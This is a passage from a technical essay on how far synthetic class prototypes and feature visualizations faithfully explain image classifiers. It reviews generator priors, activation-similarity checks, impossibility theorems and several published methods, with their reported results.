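where $p$ is the class probability at the solution. Solving these numerically for two values of $v$ gives two prototypes:

| Data behind the prior | $v$ | $x_1$ (object) | $x_2$ (mark) | Mark's share of the logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
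| Almost no marks | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 8% |
| Marks common | 1 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 90% |

The classifier is the same in both rows. Someone who sees the first picture will think the classifier recognizes the object, while someone who sees the second will conclude, more accurately, that it detects watermarks. A generator trained on data without watermarked photos would produce the first picture, so cleaning the generator's training data can make this fault in the classifier harder to find.

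The prior can also add a feature that the classifier ignores. Suppose a different classifier has the logit $x_1$ and pays no attention to the mark, but in the prior's data marks appear mostly on pictures of the object, with a correlation of 0.9 and both variances equal to 1. The solution is now about $x_1 = 0.40$ and $x_2 = 0.36$. The mark appears almost as strongly as the object, although removing it would leave the logit unchanged. Both examples follow from one formula,

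$$x^* = (1 - p)\, \Sigma w$$

in which $w$ holds the classifier's weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the prior. The picture shows the weights only after the prior has rescaled and mixed them. With two features anyone can undo that by hand, but nobody can write down the equivalent of $\Sigma$ for an image generator.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) describes how a generator that fills in missing parts of a photo can reproduce correlations from its training data. If horses and image source tags often occur together in that data, the generator will add a tag when a horse is present. A classifier trained on the same data may have learned the same association, so a tag in the picture doesn't reveal which network is responsible. Using different training data for the generator avoids the shared bias, but the generator may then never learn to draw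 the tags.

### One generator, several classifiers

If the generator stays the same and the classifier changes, consistent differences between the pictures must come from the classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues relied on this in their 2016 experiment with altered photographs. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, one for each kind of alteration. Each network learned the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each. They then used a single generator, trained on ordinary photos, to make prototypes for all three.

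In the same networks, the ordinary classes often produced coherent objects in natural colours, while the altered classes produced cut-up, miscoloured or blurred ones. So a classifier can override what this generator learned about layout, colour and sharpness, which is evidence against the worry that learned priors can only produce images like those they were trained on.

The conditions were favourable, though. Each network had to distinguish between classes such as blurred and sharp mowers, and since blur was the only difference between those two, it was bound to affect the logits strongly. A feature with a modest influence might not have appeared in the pictures. The researchers also judged the pictures by eye and did not measure how much of each alteration survived.

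The larger gap is that the test shows the generator did not erase features the classifiers relied on, but not whether it added others. If a classifier first converts every image to greyscale, colour cannot affect its logits, yet the generator would still draw that classifier's prototypes in colour. None of the three altered datasets contains a case like this, where a correct prototype would leave something out.

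A second experiment examined why some prototypes showed only part of an object. Dogs often appeared as patches of fur, and school buses were half outside the frame. To test whether the method was the cause, Nguyen and colleagues took five such classes and moved the canonical photos, which show the object in its standard view, from each into a new class. They added altered copies to bring each of the ten resulting classes to about 1,300 images, then trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The new classes produced whole buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on their feet. The five original classes produced pictures much like the earlier ones.

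The generator can therefore draw a whole bus. The researchers' explanation for the usual fragments is that canonical photos are rare in those classes:

| Prototypes not canonical | Canonical photos | Prototypes often canonical | Canonical photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
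| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

Cups and joysticks have almost the same share of canonical photos but opposite results, so that share probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The retraining also changed the task, because the standard view was now what separated one bus class from the other. The retrained network therefore doesn't show whether the original ignored whole buses or only scored close-ups higher.

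Nguyen and colleagues also followed one network through its training. Early prototypes for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, but by about 300,000 training steps they showed the garment itself. The generator was the same throughout, so the ocean can't simply have been its standard background for trunks. But a network trained on a tenth of ImageNet, with a validation accuracy of only 20.2%, still produced recognizable pictures, though they were worse than those of a fully trained network with 57.4% accuracy. A recognizable prototype therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is good.

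Picture quality also depended on how well the generator and classifier matched. The generator was trained on CaffeNet's features and produced the best prototypes for CaffeNet. Its prototypes were worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for ResNet-50, although both are stronger classifiers. The researchers could not tell whether the mismatch caused this or whether the gradient deteriorated on its way through deeper networks. The subject of the classifier's training images seems to have made less difference, because the same generator worked well for an AlexNet that had almost the same design as CaffeNet but was trained on 205 kinds of place. A user who compared the prototypes of CaffeNet and ResNet-50 could easily conclude that ResNet-50 had learned vaguer concepts, when the difference came from the method.

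It is sometimes easier to tell where a picture's content came from when the prior is weak. *Probing the Probes* used no generator, only random transformations of the image after each step of the search. The search targeted directions in a network's latent space that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "car". Some directions were derived from classification and others from segmentation. The classification-based directions produced boats with more water and cars with more road than the segmentation-based ones did. Both sets of pictures came from the same search, and random transformations contain no information about water or roads, so the difference must reflect what the directions had captured.

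### What diffusion models add

A diffusion model is a far stronger prior than random transformations, and it can determine whether a picture contains anything recognizable. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features inside diffusion models, not classes of a classifier, but it offers an unusually direct comparison. It ran the same search from random noise and from an image that the diffusion model had generated with the target feature strengthened. From noise, the search returned dense fragments or more noise for every channel tested. From the generated image, it returned feathers, flowers, or trees and hills for some of the same channels. Those channels may respond to feathers and flowers, as the pictures are meant to show, but the runs from noise provide no independent support for this.

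*Diffexplainer* (2024) searches for a text embedding, the vector that controls what a text-to-image model draws, that maximizes the classifier's score for a class. It criticizes the 2016 generator for reflecting its own training data instead of the features the classifier uses. For the class "bee", the embedding moved toward "flower" and the model drew flowers, which the paper takes as a hint of bias in the dataset. The paper's criticism also applies to its own method, since text-to-image models were also trained on many pictures of bees on flowers. But a picture of flowers without a bee is better evidence about the classifier than a picture of a bee on a flower. If the classifier gives the flowers a high score for "bee", it is responding to something other than a bee, whatever led the diffusion model to draw them.

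*DEXTER* replaces the embedding with ordinary words. A language model, BERT, fills six blanks in a sentence of the form "a picture of a … with … and …", and the search adjusts a vector that steers BERT's choice of words. Stable Diffusion then generates a picture from the sentence. Six entries from BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 carry at most about 90 bits of information, which is all the classifier can contribute apart from any later selection among finished pictures. The diffusion model and its random noise determine everything else, including details such as shadows, so the words are much better evidence about the classifier than those details are.

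The best evidence for the words comes from Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. For a classifier trained on it, *DEXTER* found the words "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, none of which names a bird. The researchers then used the words to sort the real training photos into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and trained a new classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the same training method used the true group labels. These results on real photographs confirm that the words evidently described a real weakness in the original classifier.

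The results on ImageNet are more mixed. The researchers chose 15 classes in which the five most important internal features were all spurious, according to an annotated dataset called SalientImageNet, and 15 in which all five belonged to the object. For every class they generated 100 pictures from each kind of prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the class:

| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
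| --- | --- | --- |
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| *Diffexplainer* | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| *DEXTER* | 63.0 | 87.9 |

For the core classes, the search raised the score by about one and a half points over using the class name alone. Nine of the 30 classes, including tiger, cello and golf ball, scored 100 out of 100 from the name. Stable Diffusion can therefore produce a convincing tiger that the classifier labels as a tiger, with no search at all, and the high score does not show that the picture's details matter to the classifier. "Dogsled", one of the examples in *DEXTER*, scored 98 from its name. SalientImageNet provides separate evidence from real photos that this classifier relies on spurious features for the class, but a generated snowy landscape adds little to that evidence.

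The gain was about 20 points for the spurious classes, where the method should help if it finds context that the classifier relies on. Scores vary widely between classes, with standard deviations of 30 to 40 points. In a related test, the researchers added visual cues from *DEXTER*'s written reports to the class name, and the average score over all 30 classes rose from 64.7 to 81.1. "Hockey puck" rose from 0 to 79 with cues about ice hockey and player confrontations, and "snorkel" from 41 to 94 with cues about young people and sharks. "Rifle" fell from 85 to 68, so the test can also expose a bad cue.

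These gains may arise because the classifier relies on hockey players to recognize a puck, or because Stable Diffusion draws pucks badly from the bare word and better once the prompt mentions hockey. The researchers also started the search from misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and found almost the same final scores, so the starting word matters little. This doesn't test what Stable Diffusion adds around the final words, because a prompt containing "tiger" will produce the same grass wherever the search began.

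Two classifiers trained to judge age give a cleaner comparison. One learned from data in which men were overrepresented among people in their twenties and women among people in their fifties, while the other learned from balanced data. Both were paired with the same generator. The reports for the first classifier correctly listed too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one, but they also listed problems with the range of skin tones and said the faces in the older group looked too young. The researchers had introduced only the gender imbalance, so the other problems could come from the classifier, from the faces Stable Diffusion usually generates, or from chance. A reader of the report would attribute all of them to the classifier.

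### Turning the classifier's share up and down

The balance between the two contributions can be made an explicit setting. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a whole distribution of pictures instead of a single best one. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they want the one closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another. The solution is

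$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of natural images, $s(x)$ is the activation of the unit under study and $Z(\beta)$ makes the total probability 1. At $\beta = 0$ the pictures come from the prior alone, and a larger $\beta$ gives the unit more influence. If $s(x)$ is the log-probability of a class and $\beta = 1$, this is the $p(x \mid c)$ of Bayes' rule again. Drawing samples from it, instead of taking its peak, avoids the problem that the most probable input is unlike typical ones.

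Raising $\beta$ doesn't necessarily correct a bad prior. In the watermark example, the formula's pictures average $(\beta, 3v\beta)$, so the ratio of mark to object stays at $3v$ as $\beta$ rises. Since $q_\beta(x)$ is zero wherever $p(x)$ is zero, no value of $\beta$ can produce a feature that the prior rules out entirely.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as the prior. Their targets were internal features, not class logits, so the results apply to class prototypes only by analogy. For one feature they generated 2,000 pictures at each of three strengths and measured how far each set had moved from the diffusion model's ordinary output. The measure was the kernel inception distance, which compares two sets of images and is near zero when they are alike:

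| Pictures | Average activation | Distance from ordinary output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Weak guidance | 6.17 | 29.7 |
| Medium guidance | 10.28 | 49.5 |
| Strong guidance | 16.17 | 64.7 |

The guidance clearly changes the pictures the diffusion model generates. But the distance doesn't show whether the change is useful or harmful, because it grows both when the new pictures show the feature clearly and when they contain artifacts.

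Activation strength can also change what a feature appears to mean. At low activation, one feature produced green, court-like surfaces with line markings, mostly without a visible ball. At high activation, it produced tennis balls in varied surroundings. A user who saw only the high-activation pictures would not learn that courts also activate the feature. This is only one example, but the usual practice of maximizing the score always produces high-activation pictures.

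To test the effect of the prior, Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photos of faces. One automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the result and that users should interpret every picture in light of the prior used to generate it. The conclusion is reasonable, but both scores measure how good an image looks, so a generator that turned every feature into an attractive face could score well and still mislead users.

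A more telling experiment added a second objective to the search, agreement with a text prompt describing a great white shark. Among pictures that activated the DINOv3 feature about equally, between 16.1 and 17.7, the content changed drastically as agreement with the prompt increased. When a reference photo replaced the prompt, the search increasingly reproduced that photo while the feature stayed about as active. Very different pictures can therefore activate a feature about equally, and the other terms in the search determine which of them the user sees. An ordinary prior is also such a term, though it pulls the search toward common pictures instead of sharks.

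The experiments also tested *DEXTER*, a prompt-based search, on a feature that seems to respond to wing-like patterns. It reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the limits of language, since many internal features have no short description. They were testing a rival to their own method on a single feature, but their explanation is consistent with how little information six words can carry. They accept that prompts can work for class outputs. They also concede that their own method's prior of natural images may miss unnatural patterns that influence the model, which is the danger Montavon and colleagues saw in an overfitted prior.

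### Separating out the decoder's distortions

*Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022) corrects for some of the generator's share by adding a reference picture. It uses reconstructions of real photos rather than prototypes, but the problem is the same. The method runs a photo through a classifier up to some layer, then trains a decoder to rebuild the photo from that layer's activations, which shows what the layer has kept. If the result is blurry, either the classifier discarded the detail or the decoder failed to reproduce it.

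Schneider and Vlachos train a second network that has the same architecture but works as a plain autoencoder, so its encoder learns to preserve the photo instead of classifying it. The user compares the photo, the plain reconstruction and the reconstruction from the classifier's features, and attributes a missing detail to the classifier only if the plain reconstruction kept it. With greyscale pictures of handbags, for example, both reconstructions lost the fine texture, so that loss isn't evidence about the classifier. Only the plain reconstruction kept the grey tones, and Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on them.

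A linear example shows why this can work. Suppose each input consists of two independent numbers, $x_1$ with variance 4 and $x_2$ with variance 1, and the network may pass on only one of them. The plain autoencoder passes on $x_1$, because dropping $x_2$ gives an average squared error of only 1. A classifier whose output depends on $x_2$ passes on $x_2$ instead. Its decoder receives no information about $x_1$, so it fills in the mean. The error rises to 4, but the classifier's reconstruction has the exact value of $x_2$.

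As a numerical check, Schneider and Vlachos trained new classifiers on the reconstructions. If the pictures made from a classifier's features contain what matters for classification, a new network should learn more from them than from the plain reconstructions, even though they resemble the photos less. This held at the second-to-last layer of a small ResNet on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, where training on the feature-based pictures gave 60.2% accuracy, against 53.2% for the plain ones. At the last layer the order reversed, with 38.9% against 50.8%. This exception matters for prototypes because the last layer produces the class scores.

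The decoder could also be trained partly to make the original classifier label its pictures correctly. When this was its only training goal, the decoder produced unrecognizable images, much as a search without a prior does. Giving reconstruction even a small weight made the shapes recognizable and barely changed the accuracy of new classifiers trained on the pictures, which went from 90.3% to 90.1% in one setting with pictures of clothing.

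A classifier can yield realistic reconstructions without having learned anything. Reconstructions from the features of an untrained classifier, which was right 10% of the time on ten classes, were closer to the photos (an error of 5.4) than those from a trained one (6.1). Random weights preserve much of an image, while training discards information the task doesn't need.

The correction is less reliable when features tend to occur together. A decoder trained to minimize squared error returns roughly the average of all training images that fit the features it receives. If the classifier passes on only "lawn mower" and most mowers in the data stand on grass, the decoder will draw grass. If the photo also has grass, so will the plain reconstruction, and the grass will seem to have passed through the classifier. Unusual photos can reveal the substitution. In one CIFAR-100 example, the reconstruction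 from the classifier's last layer put greenery under a palm tree that stood on a sandy beach. In another, it showed a Black girl as a white woman, and the classifier also got the label wrong. Schneider and Vlachos interpret these changes as signs of what the classifier had discarded. The replacements presumably came from whatever was most common in the training photos.

The 59 participants in the user study saw only the photo and the classifier's version, so the study did not test the three-way comparison. It left out the plain reconstructions because, for these simple images, they were very close to the originals.

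For a prototype, the nearest equivalent of the plain reconstruction is what the generator draws without the classifier, such as pictures made from the class name alone or the unguided output of a diffusion model. Comparing the prototype with these pictures would expose a background that the generator draws every time, but not the mark in the example with correlated features. That search stops at $(0, 0)$ without the classifier and at $(0.40, 0.36)$ with it, so the mark appears only when the classifier is used, and a user would naturally attribute it to the classifier. Changing the mark while leaving the object alone would show that the mark doesn't affect the score.

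## Whether the classifier processes a prototype as it processes real images

A feature that raises the score of a synthetic picture may do little for real photographs. A classifier computes its logits through dozens of layers, and two inputs can reach the same high logit for "lawn mower" while activating mostly different units. So even if every detail of a prototype comes from the classifier and none from a generator, the prototype can still mislead users about how the classifier recognizes real mowers. The second premise of the case against prototypes is that the classifier processes them differently from real images, and testing it requires looking inside the network.

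### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photos of cats share features such as paws, so any two of them should activate some of the same units. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a good prototype of "cat" should activate those units too. For each layer, they measure how alike two inputs are with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the units from least to most active. For $n$ units without ties it is

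$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of unit $i$. Suppose a layer has five units, and one photo gives them activations of 0, 2, 5, 1 and 9. A second photo gives 1, 3, 20, 0 and 40. Only the two weakest units have swapped places, so $\rho = 0.9$. A prototype that gives 30, 4, 50, 10 and 90 has a correlation of 0.6 with the first photo.

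The prototype's activations are also far larger than the first photo's, but this doesn't affect the result because only the order counts. Real prototypes have the same excess. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), synthetic images almost always activated units about ten times as strongly as natural images did. Stopping the search early, at the activation level of natural images, removed the excess, but the pictures looked no more natural and showed hardly any meaningful features.

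A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because any two photos have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescale it in every layer:

$$\text{path similarity} = \frac{\rho_{\text{prototype}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{prototype}}$ is the average correlation between prototypes and photos of their class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average between photos of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{different}}$ is the average between photos of different classes. A score of 1 means that prototypes correlate with photos of their class as strongly as those photos correlate with each other, and a score of 0 means that they correlate no more strongly than photos of a different class do.

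The researchers applied this check to Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, using ten randomly chosen classes and ten prototypes for each. They generated the prototypes with the standard method from *Feature Visualization*. The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, and comparing every pair of validation photos in all of them would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used a sample. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the prototypes were about as similar to photos of their own class as photos of other classes were. The similarity rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation showed the same pattern.

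The rise in similarity at the end is weak evidence that the network processes prototypes as it processes real images. The search maximizes a unit in the last layer, so the activations just before it have to become similar to those of real examples, whatever happened in earlier layers. A mismatch in the first few layers might be harmless, since a prototype could show the right object with unusual edges or textures. But the mismatch continued into layers that researchers describe as responding to parts of objects, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these prototypes don't explain how the network processes natural images.

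Geirhos and colleagues used two other sets of photographs to test whether any unfamiliar picture would fail in this way. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but newly collected photos, on which standard classifiers lose roughly 10 to 15 points of accuracy. NINCO contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Even NINCO photos of the same class produced more similar activations in the classifier than prototypes and ordinary photos did, except in the last few layers. So a moderate shift away from the training data can't explain the result, although a much larger one might.

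In many layers, two photos of the same class are only slightly more alike than two photos of different classes, which makes the rescaled score of any one such layer unreliable. If these two baseline correlations are 0.50 and 0.48, a change of 0.01 in the prototype's correlation moves its score by 0.5. The researchers dropped layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01, but some of the remaining gaps are still narrow, so the long run of low scores is better evidence than the score of any single layer.

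Geirhos and colleagues stress that a prototype must pass their check to be trusted, but that passing is not enough. Suppose every cow in the training photos stands on grass, and the unit for "cow" responds only to the grass. A prototype that shows a realistic cow on grass will activate the same units as the photos do, including those that respond to cows. It will therefore pass, and the user will wrongly conclude that the classifier recognizes cows.

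### What the maximum of a function reveals

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualizations without changing its behaviour on real images. Their theorem describes a more basic limit, which would remain even with a perfect search and no tampering. It treats a unit as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number. The user is given the exact inputs at which $f$ has its maximum and minimum, and the values at both, which is all that activation maximization could ever deliver. The theorem is about how well the user can then predict $f$ for another input.

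For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions $x$ and $x^{20}$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so a user who sees only these extremes can't tell the functions apart. At $x = 0.9$, the first function gives 0.90 and the second gives 0.12. Any prediction the user makes there will be off by at least about 0.39 for one of the two.

Someone who knows only the range of a function can always guess its midpoint and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem says that for most kinds of function, knowing where the extremes lie does not guarantee anything better. Let $D$ be any rule for turning the extremes into predictions. For every function $f$ of the given kind there is another, $f'$, of the same kind and with the same extremes, such that

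$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - D(x) \right| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

A second result covers a much easier task, telling whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Again there is usually no guarantee, and knowing more about the function seldom helps:

| What the user knows about the function | Can predict its values closely | Can tell which extreme a value is closer to |
| --- | --- | --- |
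| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downward) | No | No |
| A limit on how steep it can be | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"Linear" allows an added constant, and "no" means nothing is guaranteed. The functions $x$ and $x^{20}$ are both increasing and convex, so the example already covers the second and third rows. Convexity helps a little, because it halves the error that the theorem shows is unavoidable.

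The row for several inputs is perhaps the most surprising, because it applies even to a linear function. Suppose a logit depends on two features, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and is either $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ or $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Both functions have their maximum at (1, 1), so in either case the ideal prototype shows both features at full strength, and the user can't see that one counts nine times as much as the other. For an input with only the first feature, at full strength, the first function gives a logit of 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

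A penalty can remove this particular ambiguity. If the search subtracts $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ from its objective and stays within the permitted range, it stops at a point proportional to the weights, so the important feature appears nine times as strongly. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularization could make linear functions predictable.

They also checked whether units that behave more linearly are easier for people to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they measured how sharply the search changed direction in its first steps. Units whose searches began straighter were somewhat easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and an interpretability score from an earlier human experiment. But a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with that score (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

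Tagade and Rumbelow responded to this theorem by arguing that test accuracy offers no guarantee either. They have a point, because the theorem concerns the worst case, and a method can be useful without working for every function that someone could construct. The theorem does not rule out that people can read the prototypes of a particular network correctly.

The comparison with test accuracy is less convincing, because a random sample of test images supports a statistical guarantee. If a classifier gets 90% of 10,000 randomly drawn photos right, its accuracy on further photos from the same source is very probably within about 0.6 percentage points of 90%. No such calculation applies to a prototype, which is a single input that the search picked because it was extreme.

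No one knows how often the worst case arises in trained networks. The proofs use simple functions that ordinary training could produce, which Geirhos and colleagues count as a strength, but the proofs do not show how likely training is to produce them. The theorem therefore means that a prototype cannot prove how a classifier behaves on other inputs, but experiments are needed to determine whether prototypes are usually a good guide.

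### A search tuned for natural activations

*Prototype Generation*, by Tagade and Rumbelow, responds directly to the check on Inception-V1 by describing a search for prototypes that produce natural internal activations.

The search starts from random pixels and first adjusts them until the classifier considers all classes about equally likely. From this neutral picture it then minimizes

$$-s_c(x) + L_{\text{hf}}(x)$$

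The first term is the negative of the class logit, so minimizing it raises the logit. The second grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimizing it discourages fine noise. The program also rescales, rotates and shifts the picture at random, so only features that survive these changes can reliably raise the logit. The standard method uses similar transformations but works with the picture's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. Tagade and Rumbelow report that this makes the results less representative of natural images.

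Neither term includes internal activations. The researchers achieved the closeness they wanted by choosing the transformations. They tried 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shift on the class "goldfish" and kept the one whose prototype's activations had the highest rank correlation with the average activations of 100 goldfish photos.

They then made prototypes for 11 other randomly chosen classes, using ResNet-18 (a classifier from 2015) and Inception-V1. For each class they averaged the activations of 100 photos and compared other inputs with that average. The rank correlations, averaged over all layers, were:

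| Input compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photos of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photos of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On the scale where same-class photos score 1 and photos of other classes score 0, these averages put the prototypes at about 1.4 and 1.6. Tagade and Rumbelow also measured the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in activation, which takes magnitude into account. By this measure, the prototypes were closer to the class average than real photos were in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 150 of Inception-V1's 223.

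The improvement over the standard method is large. In three ResNet-18 examples, the new prototypes had correlations of 0.61 for "mosquito net", 0.53 for "Alaskan malamute" and 0.54 for "flute". The standard method's prototypes for the same classes had correlations of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31, all below the average of 0.41 for photos of other classes. Prototypes therefore fail the check because of the particular search used to generate them, and researchers can largely correct the problem.

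The evidence that the new prototypes do better than photographs is weaker. In the ResNet-18 results, the gap between prototypes and same-class photos is only 0.04, smaller than the spread in either set (0.06 for prototypes and 0.05 for photos). With 11 classes, it is safer to conclude that the prototypes match real photos on this measure.

The tuning also weakens the evidence, because the researchers chose the settings by the same kind of score that they later reported, so that score isn't independent evidence that the prototypes are faithful. Still, the high scores aren't just the luck of picking the best of 125 attempts, because goldfish are not among the 11 test classes and the settings carried over from ResNet-18 to a different network.

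In the tuning results, rather different searches received similar scores. The five best combinations had correlations between 0.560 and 0.564, yet some allowed rotations of only 30 degrees and another allowed 180. A search that can turn the picture upside down favors features that work in any orientation, although photos of goldfish are seldom upside down. Tagade and Rumbelow chose the setting with 180 degrees, which scored 0.001 higher than a setting with 30 degrees.

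### Closer to the average than a photograph

A prototype whose activations are closer to the class average than those of real photos is not necessarily typical of the class, though it may seem to have done especially well on the test. The same distinction between average and typical applies to pictures and codes.

Suppose that, in the class with open and folded umbrellas, one unit responds to open umbrellas and another to folded ones, so each photo gives activations of either (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the two kinds are equally common, the average is (0.5, 0.5), and every photo has an L1 distance of 1 from it. An input that half-activates both units has a distance of 0, so it is closer to the average than any photo in the class, even though the classifier has never received a photo that produced those activations.

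The same thing happens with correlations. Assume that each photo's activations are the sum of a pattern common to the class, with variance $A$ across the units, and an individual pattern unrelated to anything else, with variance $B$. Then

$$\text{corr}(\text{photo}, \text{photo}) = \frac{A}{A + B}, \qquad \text{corr}(\text{photo}, \text{average}) = \sqrt{\frac{A}{A + B}}$$

If $A = B$, the correlation between two photos is 0.5, and the correlation between a photo and the average is 0.71. An input that produced exactly the average activations would therefore correlate more strongly with each photo than the photos do with each other. We should expect a picture without individual detail to score higher than real photos.

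*Feature Accentuation* (2024) found such scores with a different method, and with pairs of images instead of a class average. Its search starts from a real photo $x_0$ and maximizes

$$s_c(x) - \lambda \lVert a_\ell(x) - a_\ell(x_0) \rVert$$

in which $a_\ell$ stands for the activations in some layer $\ell$, usually an early one. The penalty keeps the changed picture close to the original, as the network represents it. The experiment repeated the check of Geirhos and colleagues with Pearson correlation. Ordinary visualizations again did poorly, which is a second finding of the mismatch. The altered photos correlated more strongly with photos of the class than those photos did with each other, and the paper calls them "supernatural".

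With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the pictures drifted towards ordinary visualizations even though the search had started from a photograph. A very high $\lambda$ gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers, and moderate values gave the best results. *Feature Accentuation* nevertheless warns that a realistic picture doesn't guarantee a good explanation. In one example, the search altered a photo of an iguana to raise the logit for "school bus", one of the logits that the iguana suppressed most. An observer could easily think that the classifier had detected something bus-like in the iguana.

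Users may well want a prototype that leaves out individual detail, and Tagade and Rumbelow include closeness to the average in their definition. For the second premise, though, the natural benchmark is a score about equal to that of real photos. A prototype that scores higher differs from real photos in another way.

### Two predictions about photographs

Better evidence comes from using a prototype to predict how the classifier will handle real images, then testing the prediction. Tagade and Rumbelow did this twice. One prediction was based on ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown", which prominently showed a light-skinned face. They predicted that the classifier would recognize gowns more often on lighter-skinned people than on darker-skinned ones. To test this, they collected 50 photos of each group from the internet, trying to keep quality, setting and size comparable.

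Their second prediction came from comparing the prototypes for "gown" and "mortarboard", the flat square cap worn at graduations. The mortarboard prototype contained only a faint face, so they expected the classifier to mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was visible. They tested this on photos of mortarboards with and without faces, and made sure that the photos with faces showed no gowns.

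| Photos | Accuracy | Average probability of "academic gown" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gowns on lighter-skinned people | 72.5% | 0.62 |
| Gowns on darker-skinned people | 60% | 0.54 |
| Mortarboards without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 |
| Mortarboards with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 |

Both results went in the predicted direction, but the first is weak. An accuracy of 72.5% is impossible with 50 photos, since that would be 36.25 correct answers. Forty photos per group would fit both figures, with 29 and 24 correct, but the paper doesn't report that number. Even with 50 per group, the gap of 12.5 points would have a standard error of about 9.4 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +31 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true gap of that size four times out of five would take about 220 photos per group.

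Tagade and Rumbelow also report that lighter-skinned people are overrepresented among ImageNet's training photos of gowns. This makes the prediction more plausible, but it doesn't show that the classifier's accuracy differs.

The mortarboard result is stronger. If those groups also had about 50 photos each, the gap of 21.8 points would be almost three standard errors. The average probability of "academic gown" also rose from 0.05 to 0.25 when a face was visible, which fits the idea that the face itself affects the classification. But the difference could have other causes, since a cap on someone's head usually takes up less of the photo than a cap on its own, and the viewer sees it from another angle. Pasting a face next to the same cap would have separated these explanations.

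The prototypes' contribution to the predictions is also uncertain. Someone who knows that graduates wear gowns and caps together might have predicted the confusion without seeing either picture, and the study had no comparison group that made predictions without prototypes. Two predictions for one classifier are a promising start, but they provide little evidence of how often such predictions come true.

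### Evidence from newer classifiers

Inception-V1 and ResNet-18 are both more than ten years old. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested visualization methods on five classifiers with designs from 2015 to 2022, including two vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate every patch to all the others. Their closest measure to path similarity is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the mean and spread of their features in a network. They computed it between prototypes and real photos, using features from late in each classifier.

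*VITAL* is also the name of their own method, which gives up activation maximization for classes. It takes 50 random photos of the class and records the activations in each channel, meaning the outputs of one filter at all positions in the picture. It then adjusts a synthetic picture until its activations have the same distribution. To compare two distributions, the program sorts both lists of values and takes the average squared difference between values of equal rank. The table sets this method beside the standard one, with distances in each classifier's own features and the share of prototypes that the classifier assigned to the intended class:

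| Classifier | Distance, standard | Distance, *VITAL* | Intended class, standard | Intended class, *VITAL* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 422 | 59 | 21% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.63 | 0.27 | 16% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60 | 3.9 | 60% | 99.97% |
| ViT-L-16 | 991 | 126 | 25% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 1,983 | 147 | 17% | 90% |

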